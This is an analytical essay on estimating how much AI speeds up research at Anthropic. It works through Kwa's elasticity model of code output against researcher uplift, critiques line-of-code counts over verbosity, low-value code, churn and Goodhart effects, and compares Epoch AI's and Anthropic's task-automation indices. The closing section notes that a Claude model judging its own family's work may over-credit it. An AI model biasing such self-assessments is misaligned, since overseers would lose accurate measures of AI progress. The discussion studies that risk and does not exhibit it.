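A higher σ has two opposite effects. It makes any given coding speedup more valuable, which produces the (ln M)/2 term, and it lowers the speedup needed to explain the observed M, which produces the −1 term. The two effects cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter of 2026 was close to that number by coincidence.

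Kwa also uses M to rule out some values of σ. At σ = 0, coding and other work are strict complements, so researchers can use more code only if they do proportionally more other work. Even if coding were instant, they could do only 1/(1 − a) times as much other work, so M cannot exceed that. This limit is 2 when a is 0.5, and an eightfold rise would be possible only if coding took up at least 87.5% of researchers' time before AI. Kwa considers it reasonable to believe that b is below 23 and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding. If both are true, σ is at least 0.5.

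### The estimate at other values of M

The formulas give very different results for other quarters. The third-quarter figure below comes from Anthropic's amended filing, as quoted by Europa Press, and may count more kinds of code than the earlier figures.

| Period | M | U at σ = 0.5 | U at σ = 1 | U at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.5 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| First quarter 2026 | 5.8 | 2.48 | 2.41 | 2.34 |
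| Second quarter 2026 | 8 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 45 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 12.2 |

The estimate varies by 6% between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 when M = 8, and by more than threefold when M = 45. By the first-order formula, ln U is about 40 times as sensitive to σ at M = 45 as at M = 8. U has no upper limit at σ = 2, but at σ = 0.5 other work is such a bottleneck that U could never exceed 4 however much code people wrote, and the estimate of 3.7 is close to that limit.

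M = 45 is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's assumptions about what is plausible. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding can at most double their coding hours, so b must be at least 22.5 whatever σ is. At σ = 0.5, b would have to be about 550, and researchers would spend only 4% of their time coding.

The value of a matters even at M = 8. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about it and that a more thorough analysis should vary it. Doing so gives:

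| Coding share before AI (a) | U at M = 8, σ from 0.5 to 2 | U at M = 45, σ from 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8–1.9 | 2.0–5.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.7–2.9 | 3.7–12.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.3–4.5 | 8.4–22.6 |

At M = 8 and σ = 1, U exceeds 2 only if a is above one third. That seems likely for research engineers, but much less certain for scientists who mostly plan experiments and interpret results. An average over everyone who merges code is weak evidence about those scientists.

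Anthropic could remove most of the uncertainty about σ by asking its staff roughly how much of their time they now spend on code. M, a and h together determine b, and the equation for time allocation then gives σ. If a is 0.5 and staff now spend between 30% and 70% of their time on code, U at M = 45 is between 5.6 and 8.1, a much narrower range than 3.7 to 12.2.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

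So far the model treats all code alike. But AI probably speeds up a plotting script more than a change to the training system, and the training system matters more. Kwa's second model splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, which are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of 0.5). He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. Coding still takes half of researchers' time, and the elasticity between coding and other work is 1.

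If half of coding time went to low-stakes code before AI, an eightfold rise in total lines implies a speedup of 22.6 times on low-stakes code and 2.8 times on high-stakes code. The uplift is then 2.49 instead of 2.83, because much of the additional code is low-stakes. Kwa considers low-stakes shares between 30% and 90% plausible. A smaller share would require a speedup of more than 45 times on low-stakes code, and a larger one would leave too little time for work such as code review and big experiments. Over that range, he gets uplifts from 2.33 to 2.66.

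There is a slip in the formula behind this range. Kwa assumes optimal time allocation, but his weights for the two kinds of code are consistent with it only when the low-stakes share is 50%. For a share of 90%, his weights imply that researchers should have been spending 75% of their coding time on low-stakes code before AI. Choosing weights that make the original division of time optimal changes the results as follows:

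| Low-stakes share of coding before AI | U in Kwa's note | U with consistent weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.66 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 70% | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| 90% | 2.33 | 2.76 |

The uplift now rises with the low-stakes share instead of falling, but it stays above 2 throughout, so the correction doesn't weaken Kwa's conclusion. His assumption that high-stakes code gets a cube-root speedup probably matters more, and he offers no data for it.

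### How the result could fail

For a = 0.5, U falls below 2 if useful code rose less than about 3.4-fold to 4.5-fold, depending on σ. For U to be below 2, the eightfold count would have to overstate the rise in useful code roughly twofold. Kwa lists three plausible ways this could happen.

AI may write more lines of code than people do for the same function. Correcting for this with a verbosity factor of 1.83, a rough estimate from a small METR experiment, reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's two-tier model then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that verbosity inflates the count by much more than a factor of 2, because output per person more than tripled after late 2025, when he says AI was already writing most of the code, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

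People may also write code that does something new but barely helps the research. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw a project's task dependencies and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that nobody would have done when it took more effort, but that people do in large quantities once it takes little. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code when it could produce a working app in one attempt. An app that would have taken months now took minutes, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that he never valued them much.

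In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly valuable, but if Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, it would be wrong to credit Claude with four years' worth of progress.

The model already allows for some barely useful code. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a line of code takes an eighth of the time it used to, while an hour of a researcher's time is worth 2.83 times as much. A line is therefore worth writing if it is at least 2.83/8, or 35%, as valuable as the least valuable line worth writing before AI. Kwa concludes that the estimate should be discounted further only if there is more barely useful code than this predicts. He also suggests a minimum value for such code. Most people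 at METR get a speedup of less than 25 on it, so it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code that would have taken equally long by hand. Otherwise they would do better to write the core code.

METR's note on task substitution gives a reason to think the allowance may be too small. Tamkin and McCrory use the same Cobb-Douglas logic to estimate that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They assume a fivefold speedup on types of task that make up 11% of work, and multiply 0.11 by ln 5. METR objects that people may ask Claude only for the tasks within each type that it does fastest, in which case an enormous speedup on those tasks could add very little value. "Code" is a very broad type of task, and dividing it into two tiers only partly answers this objection.

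Finally, researchers may not allocate their time optimally. Kwa mentions convenience, company policy and the fun of coding with AI. METR adds that people act on the speedup they perceive, which may be wrong, and that they may spend time on AI tools now to learn how to use them. Kwa expects this problem to grow with the uplift, but expects verbosity to stay closer to a constant factor. That makes the model harder to apply at M = 45. If the count is comparable with earlier ones, it would have to overstate useful code at least tenfold to bring U below 2 when a = 0.5. However, nobody has shown that the overstatement is still only twofold or threefold.

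Kwa considers two other problems unlikely. The first is that AI speeds people up more than twentyfold on a small amount of low-stakes code and hardly at all on anything else. People now write very little code by hand, so he thinks AI must be speeding up the rest somewhat. The second is that the number of people in the denominator has shrunk. He says Anthropic's chart counts everyone who authored a change in the previous twelve months, so new contributors from sales, for example, would usually lower the average. The multiple would be too high only if many occasional contributors had stopped coding, which he thinks improbable.

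Some considerations suggest a higher uplift. If AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI. The question covered the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway, so it measured something close to the uplift on old tasks, which should be lower than the uplift in value. However, Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower than staff reported.

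### Rush's objection

In a comment on a draft of the note, printed in a footnote, Nate Rush finds it plausible that a single researcher gets twice as much done with AI, but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one number. Rush says "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully" in the early days of self-improving AI. Rush also gives more weight to the caveats. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise is only about a 2.5-fold rise in real code, which Rush says is too small to support the argument.

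Rush's arithmetic is correct. Dividing 8 by 1.5 and then by 2 gives 2.7, for which the model gives a U between 1.5 and 1.8. Neither discount is extreme. Kwa's best reply is that the second discount partly double-counts, since the model already assigns the extra code a lower value. That reply works for code that researchers had good reason to write, but not for code they wrote by mistake or for fun, which Rush says makes up some of the low-value code.

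Rush also doubts that it is safe to ignore which people the figure covers. Kwa answers that his conclusion would barely change if engineers who support research had sped up more than researchers, but he concedes that Anthropic's research would have accelerated less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs. This problem seems more serious than he allows. Anthropic also sells software, and its engineers may be allocating their time well when they write thousands of lines for a product that customers want. The model would count those lines as a contribution to research.

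The two hold similar views about relying on one metric. Kwa writes that AI companies need to measure code output by more than the number of lines, and that internal data could settle at least part of the dispute about verbosity and low-value code. They disagree mainly about what to believe until such data is available.

That depends heavily on how much one trusts the assumption that researchers allocate their time optimally. Kwa reasons that researchers wouldn't have written eight times as much code unless more code was useful, so σ can't be very low. But someone confident that σ is low can use the same figures to argue that researchers are writing too much code. In the extreme case, σ is zero, and researchers still spend half their time coding but code eight times as fast. They would merge as much code as Anthropic reports, but their other work would be unchanged, so U would be 1.

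## The view that counts of code mislead

People who distrust the code figures object that lines and commits measure activity, and that a line means less once an agent can write a thousand of them in minutes. They don't usually deny that Anthropic's engineers merge far more code than they used to. Ding, in *claude code is not making your product better*, accepts that agents shorten the time to a pull request for some kinds of work, but questions whether lines per hour is the right measure. Ding argues that if engineers had become more productive, products should be improving faster per engineer.

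*Lines of code got a better publicist* gives the hypothetical example of two senior developers at a software company fifteen years ago, one of whom writes 40% more lines than the other. Nobody would call the one who wrote more the better developer on this evidence. People would ask what each had shipped and how it affected customers, revenue and reliability.

The effect of these errors on the eightfold figure depends on their size and direction, and a few of them make the count too low.

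### How programmers came to distrust line counts

Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) used lines of code, then a respectable measure, to predict the cost of software. For small projects of a familiar kind, its formula raises the program's length in thousands of lines to the power 1.05 and multiplies the result by 2.4 to get person-months of work, so 10,000 lines take about 27 person-months. Length was a workable predictor because people had to write and test every line, but with coding agents it no longer reflects the effort behind a program.

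Rating programmers by their lines of code worked less well. Capers Jones of IBM pointed out in *Measuring Programming Quality and Productivity* (1978) that measuring productivity in lines per month penalizes higher-level languages. Suppose a program needs 10,000 lines in a low-level language, which take ten months to code, plus ten months of design, testing and documentation. In a higher-level language it needs 2,000 lines and two months of coding, and the other work still takes ten months. The team finishes eight months sooner, but its measured output falls from 500 lines a month to 167. In 1979 Allan Albrecht, also at IBM, proposed counting function points instead, which are based on the inputs, outputs and files a program handles for its users, regardless of its length.

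The best-known story comes from Andy Hertzfeld, one of the original Macintosh programmers. In 1982 the managers of Apple's Lisa computer asked engineers to fill in a weekly form saying how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it about six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered −2,000. The managers soon stopped asking him to fill in the form. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1988 that people who insist on counting lines should treat them as "lines spent" rather than lines produced.

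Researchers who study programmers now tend to combine several measures. The SPACE framework, which Forsgren, Storey and colleagues published in 2021, covers satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. Counts of lines and commits measure activity, and Forsgren and colleagues warn against using activity measures alone. In IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, METR's Nate Rush pointed to SPACE and said that there is no "one right metric" for the effect of AI tools.

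### More lines for the same function

The high-level languages Jones discussed made line counts too low, whereas AI probably makes them too high, because agents tend to add comments, check for errors that cannot occur, and write a new function when the project already has one that would work.

The best experimental evidence on verbosity comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed real issues in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each issue. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though METR thinks AI likely speeds developers up more now. For the ten developers who completed issues of both types, Kwa estimates that they added 1.83 times as many lines per completed pull request with AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). He uses this estimate as his verbosity factor, though he calls it "sketchy".

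The factor of 1.83 may be too high as a measure of verbosity alone. The AI-allowed issues happened to be slightly larger, judging by the developers' forecasts. When METR divided lines by the hours developers had forecast for each issue without AI, the difference shrank to 47%, and a gap that big would arise by chance about one time in six if AI had no effect. Some of the extra lines also did something new. One developer said they put more into a project's Python tooling than they would have without AI.

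In the simplest version of Kwa's model, researcher uplift is the square root of the code output multiple. Correcting the eightfold figure for verbosity then gives:

| Verbosity factor | Where it comes from | Corrected code output multiple | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no correction | 8 | 2.8 |
| 1.22 | low end of the interval | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.47 | lines per forecast hour | 5.4 | 2.3 |
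| 1.83 | central estimate | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 2.57 | high end of the interval | 3.1 | 1.8 |

In this model, a verbosity factor of 1.83 lowers the estimated uplift by 26%, whatever the raw multiple. For the 45-fold figure in Anthropic's filing, which Europa Press quotes, the estimate would fall from 6.7 to 5.0. Verbosity therefore matters a good deal for whether uplift is above or below 2, but it can't on its own make a large gain negligible.

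The table also overcorrects slightly because it treats all of today's code as AI-written. If AI wrote 80% of the merged lines and the rest are as compact as before, the factor of 1.83 applies only to the AI-written lines. It then reduces 8 to 5.1 rather than 4.4, and the uplift is 2.3.

The larger problem is that the trial used models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the agents that Anthropic's staff use now. Programmers' guesses range from about 1.25 to 2.5, which is hardly narrower than the trial's interval.

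Kwa's main reply is that output more than tripled after AI was already writing much of the code. Switching from human to AI code can inflate the count only once. Redwood Research's outside estimate is that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged lines in late 2025 and 80% in the second quarter of 2026. With those shares and a constant verbosity factor of 1.83, the output multiples of 2.5 and 8 fall to 1.9 and 5.1, a 2.6-fold rise compared with 3.2-fold in the raw figures. For verbosity to explain the whole increase, AI's code would have had to become at least 3.2 times as wordy within about six months.

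That seems very unlikely, though Kwa doesn't rule it out. If people have so much code that they stop reading it, nothing prevents it from bloating. Three quarters of the developers in METR's trial reported reading every line the AI wrote, and an engineer who merges eight times as much code as before probably can't. The timing argument also supports the trend better than the level, because all of Anthropic's recent figures could be double the true values and still show the same growth.

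### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. One surprised reader replied that, if the count covers only code that reaches the shared repository, the quality of that code would have to have fallen a lot, but good organisations hold developers responsible for the quality of what they merge.

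The reply treats quality and value as the same thing. A tool for displaying experimental data can be correct, tidy and well tested, and still contribute almost nothing to the project. Code review mostly catches bad code and does less to stop good code that nobody needed, particularly when rejecting a colleague's finished work is more awkward than accepting it.

METR uses a similar example, an interactive dashboard, in its survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work were only between 1.4 and 2. METR had expected low-value tasks like this to cause a gap. These are people's impressions, and developers in METR's own trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Still, enthusiasm for AI should inflate both answers, so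 the gap between them is more informative than either number.

Data on released software show the gains from AI shrinking at each stage. DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, quotes figures from John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times. Programmers created or edited almost 300% more files and submitted 150% more work for review, but full software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise at all. A company could truthfully report any of these four figures as its gain from AI, and counting merged code would give one of the higher ones.

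The figures resemble those of Demirer, Musolff and Yang and may come from the same research, so they should not count as separate evidence. Downloads can also understate the value of new software, because users have limited time to try it and a better version of an existing app may attract no new users. In AI research, a tool can save weeks of work even if only five colleagues use it.

Estimates of how much low-value work lowers the eightfold figure are mostly guesswork. Kwa describes code "only 5%-20% as valuable as normal code" as one thing that could bring uplift below 2. Someone who used to merge 100 lines a day might now merge 800, of which 300 are as valuable as the old code and 500 fall in that range. The 800 lines would be worth 325 to 400 of the old ones, so useful output would have risen 3.3-fold to 4-fold. If all 800 lines are also padded by a factor of 1.83, the multiple falls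 to between 1.8 and 2.2. Most of an eightfold rise can therefore disappear without extreme assumptions, though Kwa's warning about double-counting applies if such a number goes back into the model.

Kwa's point about timing is weaker here. Each new model makes more tasks quick enough to be tempting, so the share of low-value work could have kept growing after AI was writing most of the code.

### Rewrites, copies and faults

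A count of merged lines includes lines that are later deleted. If an agent merges a 300-line module on Monday and replaces it with a different 300 lines on Wednesday and again on Friday, the week's count is 900 although the project has grown by 300. Software engineers call this churn. Copying also inflates the count, because an agent that pastes a function into four files adds four times as many lines as one that writes it once and reuses it.

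GitClear, which sells software for analysing repositories, reported in *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) that the share of new lines revised within two weeks rose from 5.5% in 2020 to 7.9% in 2024. The share of changed lines that were copied rose from 8.3% to 12.3% over a similar period. GitClear didn't separate AI-written code from the rest, so other changes in the industry may be responsible. This rise in revisions would hardly matter anyway, since it would only reduce an eightfold multiple to 7.8. The multiple would fall to about 4.2 if agents now rewrite half of their lines within weeks, but most of the published evidence predates agents that work for hours on their own.

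A company could correct for churn by counting only the lines that survive for, say, 90 days. That would suit product code better than research code. A script that tests a hypothesis may serve its purpose within an hour, and deleting it afterwards is good practice. Meanwhile, a badly designed module can survive for years because people are afraid to change it.

Academic work on code quality suggests that a count of new lines can peak while a project is accumulating problems that will slow it later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by He, Miller and colleagues, compared more than 800 open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters added much more code at first, but the increase faded after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by roughly 30% and code complexity by roughly 40%. These increases lasted, and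 they slowed later development. The projects adopted Cursor in 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not hold for stronger agents.

Developers accept many AI changes only after fixing them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Project maintainers merged 84% of them, and 55% of the merged ones went in without further changes. In METR's trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half of the developers said they often had to make major changes to clean up its code. Rejected code doesn't inflate a count of merged lines, but the count leaves out the hours people spend rejecting and repairing AI code.

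Anthropic is more positive about its own code. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly as good. If they are right, correcting for quality would reduce the older figures more than the newer ones, and growth would look steeper. Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change. A test on past changes found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Better review should keep some faults out of the merged code, but Anthropic has not published how many still get through or how often its engineers undo a merge.

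Companies that do mention bugs tend to report them as a rate. If NVIDIA's unchanged bug rate means bugs per line, then tripling its committed code also tripled the number of new bugs.

Tests and documentation are harder to classify. If an agent writes 300 lines of tests for a 100-line function, only a quarter of its lines do the job, and a human programmer might have written just 50 lines of tests. But careful tests are worth more when nobody reads the code closely. Agents can also write too few tests. In preliminary work, METR found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got a feature's core working but left out documentation and important tests. For a model like that, the missing lines would make the count too low. It seems best to report tests and documentation separately, without assuming that they are padding.

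### Work that the counts miss

Deletions cause the clearest undercount, since they add nothing to a count of added lines and reduce a count of net lines. AI could make this error larger, because people put off the tedious work of cleaning up old code but agents will do it on request.

Debugging can also take days and end in a tiny change. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Fixing one flag changes very few lines, so repository data would barely reflect how much Claude helped Anthropic's research.

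One advantage of counting lines is that splitting the same work into more commits or pull requests doesn't change the total. Whether a commit count is too high or too low depends on how often a team's agents commit and whether the team squashes branches. Squashing helps when counting lines, because it leaves out code that an agent wrote and then discarded before the merge.

In its study of OpenAI's Codex repository, Epoch AI estimates the effort behind each merged pull request instead of counting lines or commits. It asks three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI tools would need to reproduce the net change, so a difficult one-line fix or a large deletion can score many hours. Epoch AI found that on a small but growing fraction of working days, a contributor merged changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours. This method addresses several of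 the problems above if the AI models judge difficulty well, which is hard to check. It doesn't show whether the work is valuable, since a useless dashboard also takes time to build.

### When a count becomes a target

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Lines of code can track useful work as long as nobody gains from writing more. Coding agents have made the count easier to inflate, because a programmer can now ask for extra lines instead of typing them.

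There is some evidence that companies have encouraged AI use for its own sake. According to the blog vibecodehq, Amazon staff ran agents excessively to raise their scores on a company leaderboard, which increased costs without producing more work. Amazon then shut the leaderboard down, a detail the blog attributes to the Financial Times. The blog also reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, and that its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said this had brought no measurable increase in completed projects or developer productivity. Neither company was reported to reward lines of code, but the Amazon case is still a concern for code counts, because staff who run agents to climb a ranking will probably merge some of what the agents write.

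People also set themselves targets for these counts. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) describes how an engineering leader at Imprint, a credit card company, worked towards that number for some time and reached 115 pull requests in the week of November 9. Counting the best seven consecutive days instead of a calendar week raises the total by 48%, to 170, and the author jokes about cooking the numbers out of vanity. Agents on the company's cloud system wrote 153 of the 170, and the author used an agent on a laptop for the other 17, which were more nuanced or affected the user's experience. About 150 went into production, though not all of those changes had been released to users. All of this work may have been valuable, but the total doesn't measure its value, and a target of 100 gives an engineer a reason to split one change into two.

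Anthropic replies that it does not reward staff for how many lines they write, and that they produce more code simply because they use AI to write it. It also calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." If the reply is accurate, staff are not padding their code for a bonus. But engineers who know that their employer publishes its code output, and who see colleagues admired for running dozens of agents, may still merge more code than they otherwise would.

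Goodhart's law could also apply to the company as a whole. Anthropic put the 45-fold figure in a document for investors, and a company that is selling coding agents and shares has reason to prefer whichever accurate measure rises fastest. This could happen without anyone writing unnecessary code, because the company could simply not publish a slower-growing measure, such as the number of lines still in use after three months.

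### A test for verbosity

A fairly cheap experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers would take large samples of human-written and AI-written code, ask an AI model to delete as many useless lines as it can from both without changing what the programs do, and compare how much of each remains.

If 1,000 lines of human code shrink to 800 and 1,000 lines of AI code shrink to 500, a human line is equivalent to 0.8 necessary lines on average and an AI line to 0.5, so the verbosity factor is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Dividing the raw eightfold rise by 1.6 gives a corrected multiple of 5 and, in the simplest model, an uplift of 2.2. A high verbosity factor could also rule out some of the larger estimates. If researchers used to spend 70% of their time coding instead of half, that model gives an uplift of 4.3 for the raw rise, but a verbosity factor of 2 would reduce it to 2.6.

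The samples of human and AI code have to be comparable. The human code should come from the same projects and predate coding agents. Tests, production code and research scripts should be matched separately, and an automatic formatter should give both samples the same layout. The model that deletes code should not be given information about who wrote it.

The experiment also needs a reliable way to tell whether a program still works. With only a few tests to pass, the model could delete error handling that is needed only once a month. If human code comes with fewer tests, it would lose more lines for that reason alone, and the experiment would understate AI's verbosity. The model may also have the same habits as the AI that wrote the code and leave its padding in place. Researchers could estimate this error by planting useless lines in both samples and counting how many the model removes.

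Deleting lines will miss another type of verbosity. An agent may write five modules where a person would have written one short function, and deleting any line from one module would break the others. Letting the model rewrite the code as well as delete from it would help. DeLong's post includes the complaint that Anthropic ought to measure a program by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. Nobody can compute that length in general, but a rewrite that still works puts an upper bound on it. Researchers would have to tell the model to keep the code readable, or it would shorten both samples by making them incomprehensible.

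Even after all this, a count can include every line of a program that nobody needed. To estimate how much of the code is barely useful, researchers could show AI judges each change along with the project's goals and ask how much worse off the project would be without that change. Those judgements would be much less certain than a line count, and the people who ran the project could judge this better.

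## The view that companies should rate the work, not the code

Even a code count that excluded padding and useless programs would measure only coding. Some researchers would rather list everything AI researchers do and rate how much of each task AI performs. Anthropic now publishes such a measure. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, whereas Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

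A task list can rate the choice of research problem separately from the coding. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. A repository would show that Claude wrote the code, but not who chose the problem.

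Economists who study automation also prefer to analyze tasks rather than whole jobs. The economist David Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Epoch AI points out that technology has dramatically changed the work of secretaries and software engineers without fully automating either occupation.

### Epoch AI's task list

The standard source for such studies in the United States is O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each. It is too coarse for AI research. Its closest job is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of that job's 15 tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

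In June 2026 Epoch AI proposed a finer list for AI companies, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. It based the list on a literature review and brainstorming. The fourth category, "Run", has three subcategories: monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping models available to users. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge and getting the runs working properly again, and very little of this work ends up in a repository.

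Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It made especially fine divisions among tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. It did not organise the list by stage of model development, partly because tasks like writing experiment code would appear under every stage.

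Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic uses the same scale and calls the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing write-ups, without changing how people do the work or who does it |
| AL2 | Assists | AI meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
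| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person still makes the calls and stitches the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most for Anthropic's results, and it depends on how closely a person directs the work. AI may write every line of code at either level. An engineer who specifies each function and assembles the parts is collaborating with AI. If the engineer instead asks for a working data pipeline and checks it at the end, AI is leading the work.

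Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and asks for corrections. It hopes that better ratings could give forecasters a trend to extrapolate, but warns that forecasters would also need to know which tasks AI has to automate before progress accelerates sharply.

### How Anthropic builds its index

Anthropic published its automation index on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, together with figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method:

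1. Anthropic drew a sample of about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes. Of these, 378 are the most detailed categories and the other 164 are broader groupings.
3. Claude investigated how staff and agents carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, assigned the automation levels.

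To add up the levels, the company then has to decide how much each task counts. IT之家's description of the method doesn't mention the weights or any comparison with human raters, and neither does the Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026).

This list is much finer than Epoch AI's, with about 40 sampled tasks per detailed category. It is based on what people at one company did in one month. The sample can't include tasks that leave no written record, such as a conversation at a whiteboard. Those tasks probably involve choosing directions and interpreting surprises more often than the sampled tasks do. People still do most of that work, so leaving these tasks out would tend to make the index too high.

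For August, the index rated 26% of the work at AL4 and none at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so between 64% and 74% was at AL3 and less than 10% was below it. IT之家 reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, and Soni gives 1% for March. Both starting figures can be correct if the share barely changed between those months.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic is worried about a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads and makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But work can be rated AL4 without involving such decisions. Claude can lead on repairing a broken data loader without having any say in what the company trains next. The 26% is therefore not the share of important decisions that Claude makes.

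### The same ratings with different weights

The weights can change the result more than any plausible disagreement about the ratings. In the invented example below, a small team has five tasks, each with one agreed level, and the columns show four ways to weight them. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the importance weights are the team leader's opinion.

| Task | Level | Human hours now | Human hours without AI | Tokens (millions) | Importance |
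|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | AL2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 35% |
| Design experiments | AL3 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Write and debug code | AL4 | 10 | 70 | 600 | 15% |
| Monitor runs | AL4 | 5 | 20 | 200 | 5% |
| Analyse and write up | AL3 | 20 | 40 | 175 | 20% |
| Share that AI leads | | 25% | 56% | 80% | 20% |
| Share at AL3 or above | | 83% | 94% | 99.5% | 65% |

AI leads anywhere from 20% to 80% of this team's work. Counting each task once gives 40%, but that number depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the team split "choose the question" into six smaller tasks, all at AL2, AI would lead two tasks out of ten, or 20%.

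Weighting work by the hours people currently spend on it can make the measured level of automation fall as AI takes over more. If better agents cut the hours people spend on code from 10 to 2 and on monitoring from 5 to 1, the measured share of work that AI leads falls from 25% to 6%, because the work AI has taken over now gets little weight. Such an index could stay low until people had no work left to do.

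Weighting by tokens errs in the other direction, since an agent that gets stuck and retries all night adds to the total. Weighting by agents' hours would have a similar effect. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If an index counted both kinds of hours equally, six-sevenths of the weight would come from wherever agents were running.

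The hours a person would need without AI seem the best way to weight tasks when measuring a trend, because they don't shrink when AI takes over a task. But someone has to estimate them. Anthropic had Claude do this for 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, and on a set of software engineering tasks its estimates showed promising accuracy against both human estimates and tracked time. This check would be hard to run on a task like choosing a research question. Weighting by hours would also give full credit for low-value work that nobody would have done by hand.

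Forecasters care about the importance of each category of work, but they disagree about it. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On that view, code and monitoring deserve far more than the 20% weight they get in the example. Someone who thinks progress depends entirely on choosing the right problem would give them less. A company can't settle this disagreement by measuring more carefully, but it can publish the levels for each category and let readers apply their own weights.

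### Claude as the judge of Claude

A model that rates its own family's work may be biased in either direction. Claude's logs record in detail what an agent did, but a researcher's reasons for rejecting an approach may not be recorded, so the judge could give Claude too much credit. It could also give Claude too little credit by treating a person's routine approval as close direction. Using a separate model as the judge prevents the investigator from grading its own findings, but two Claude models may well make the same mistakes.

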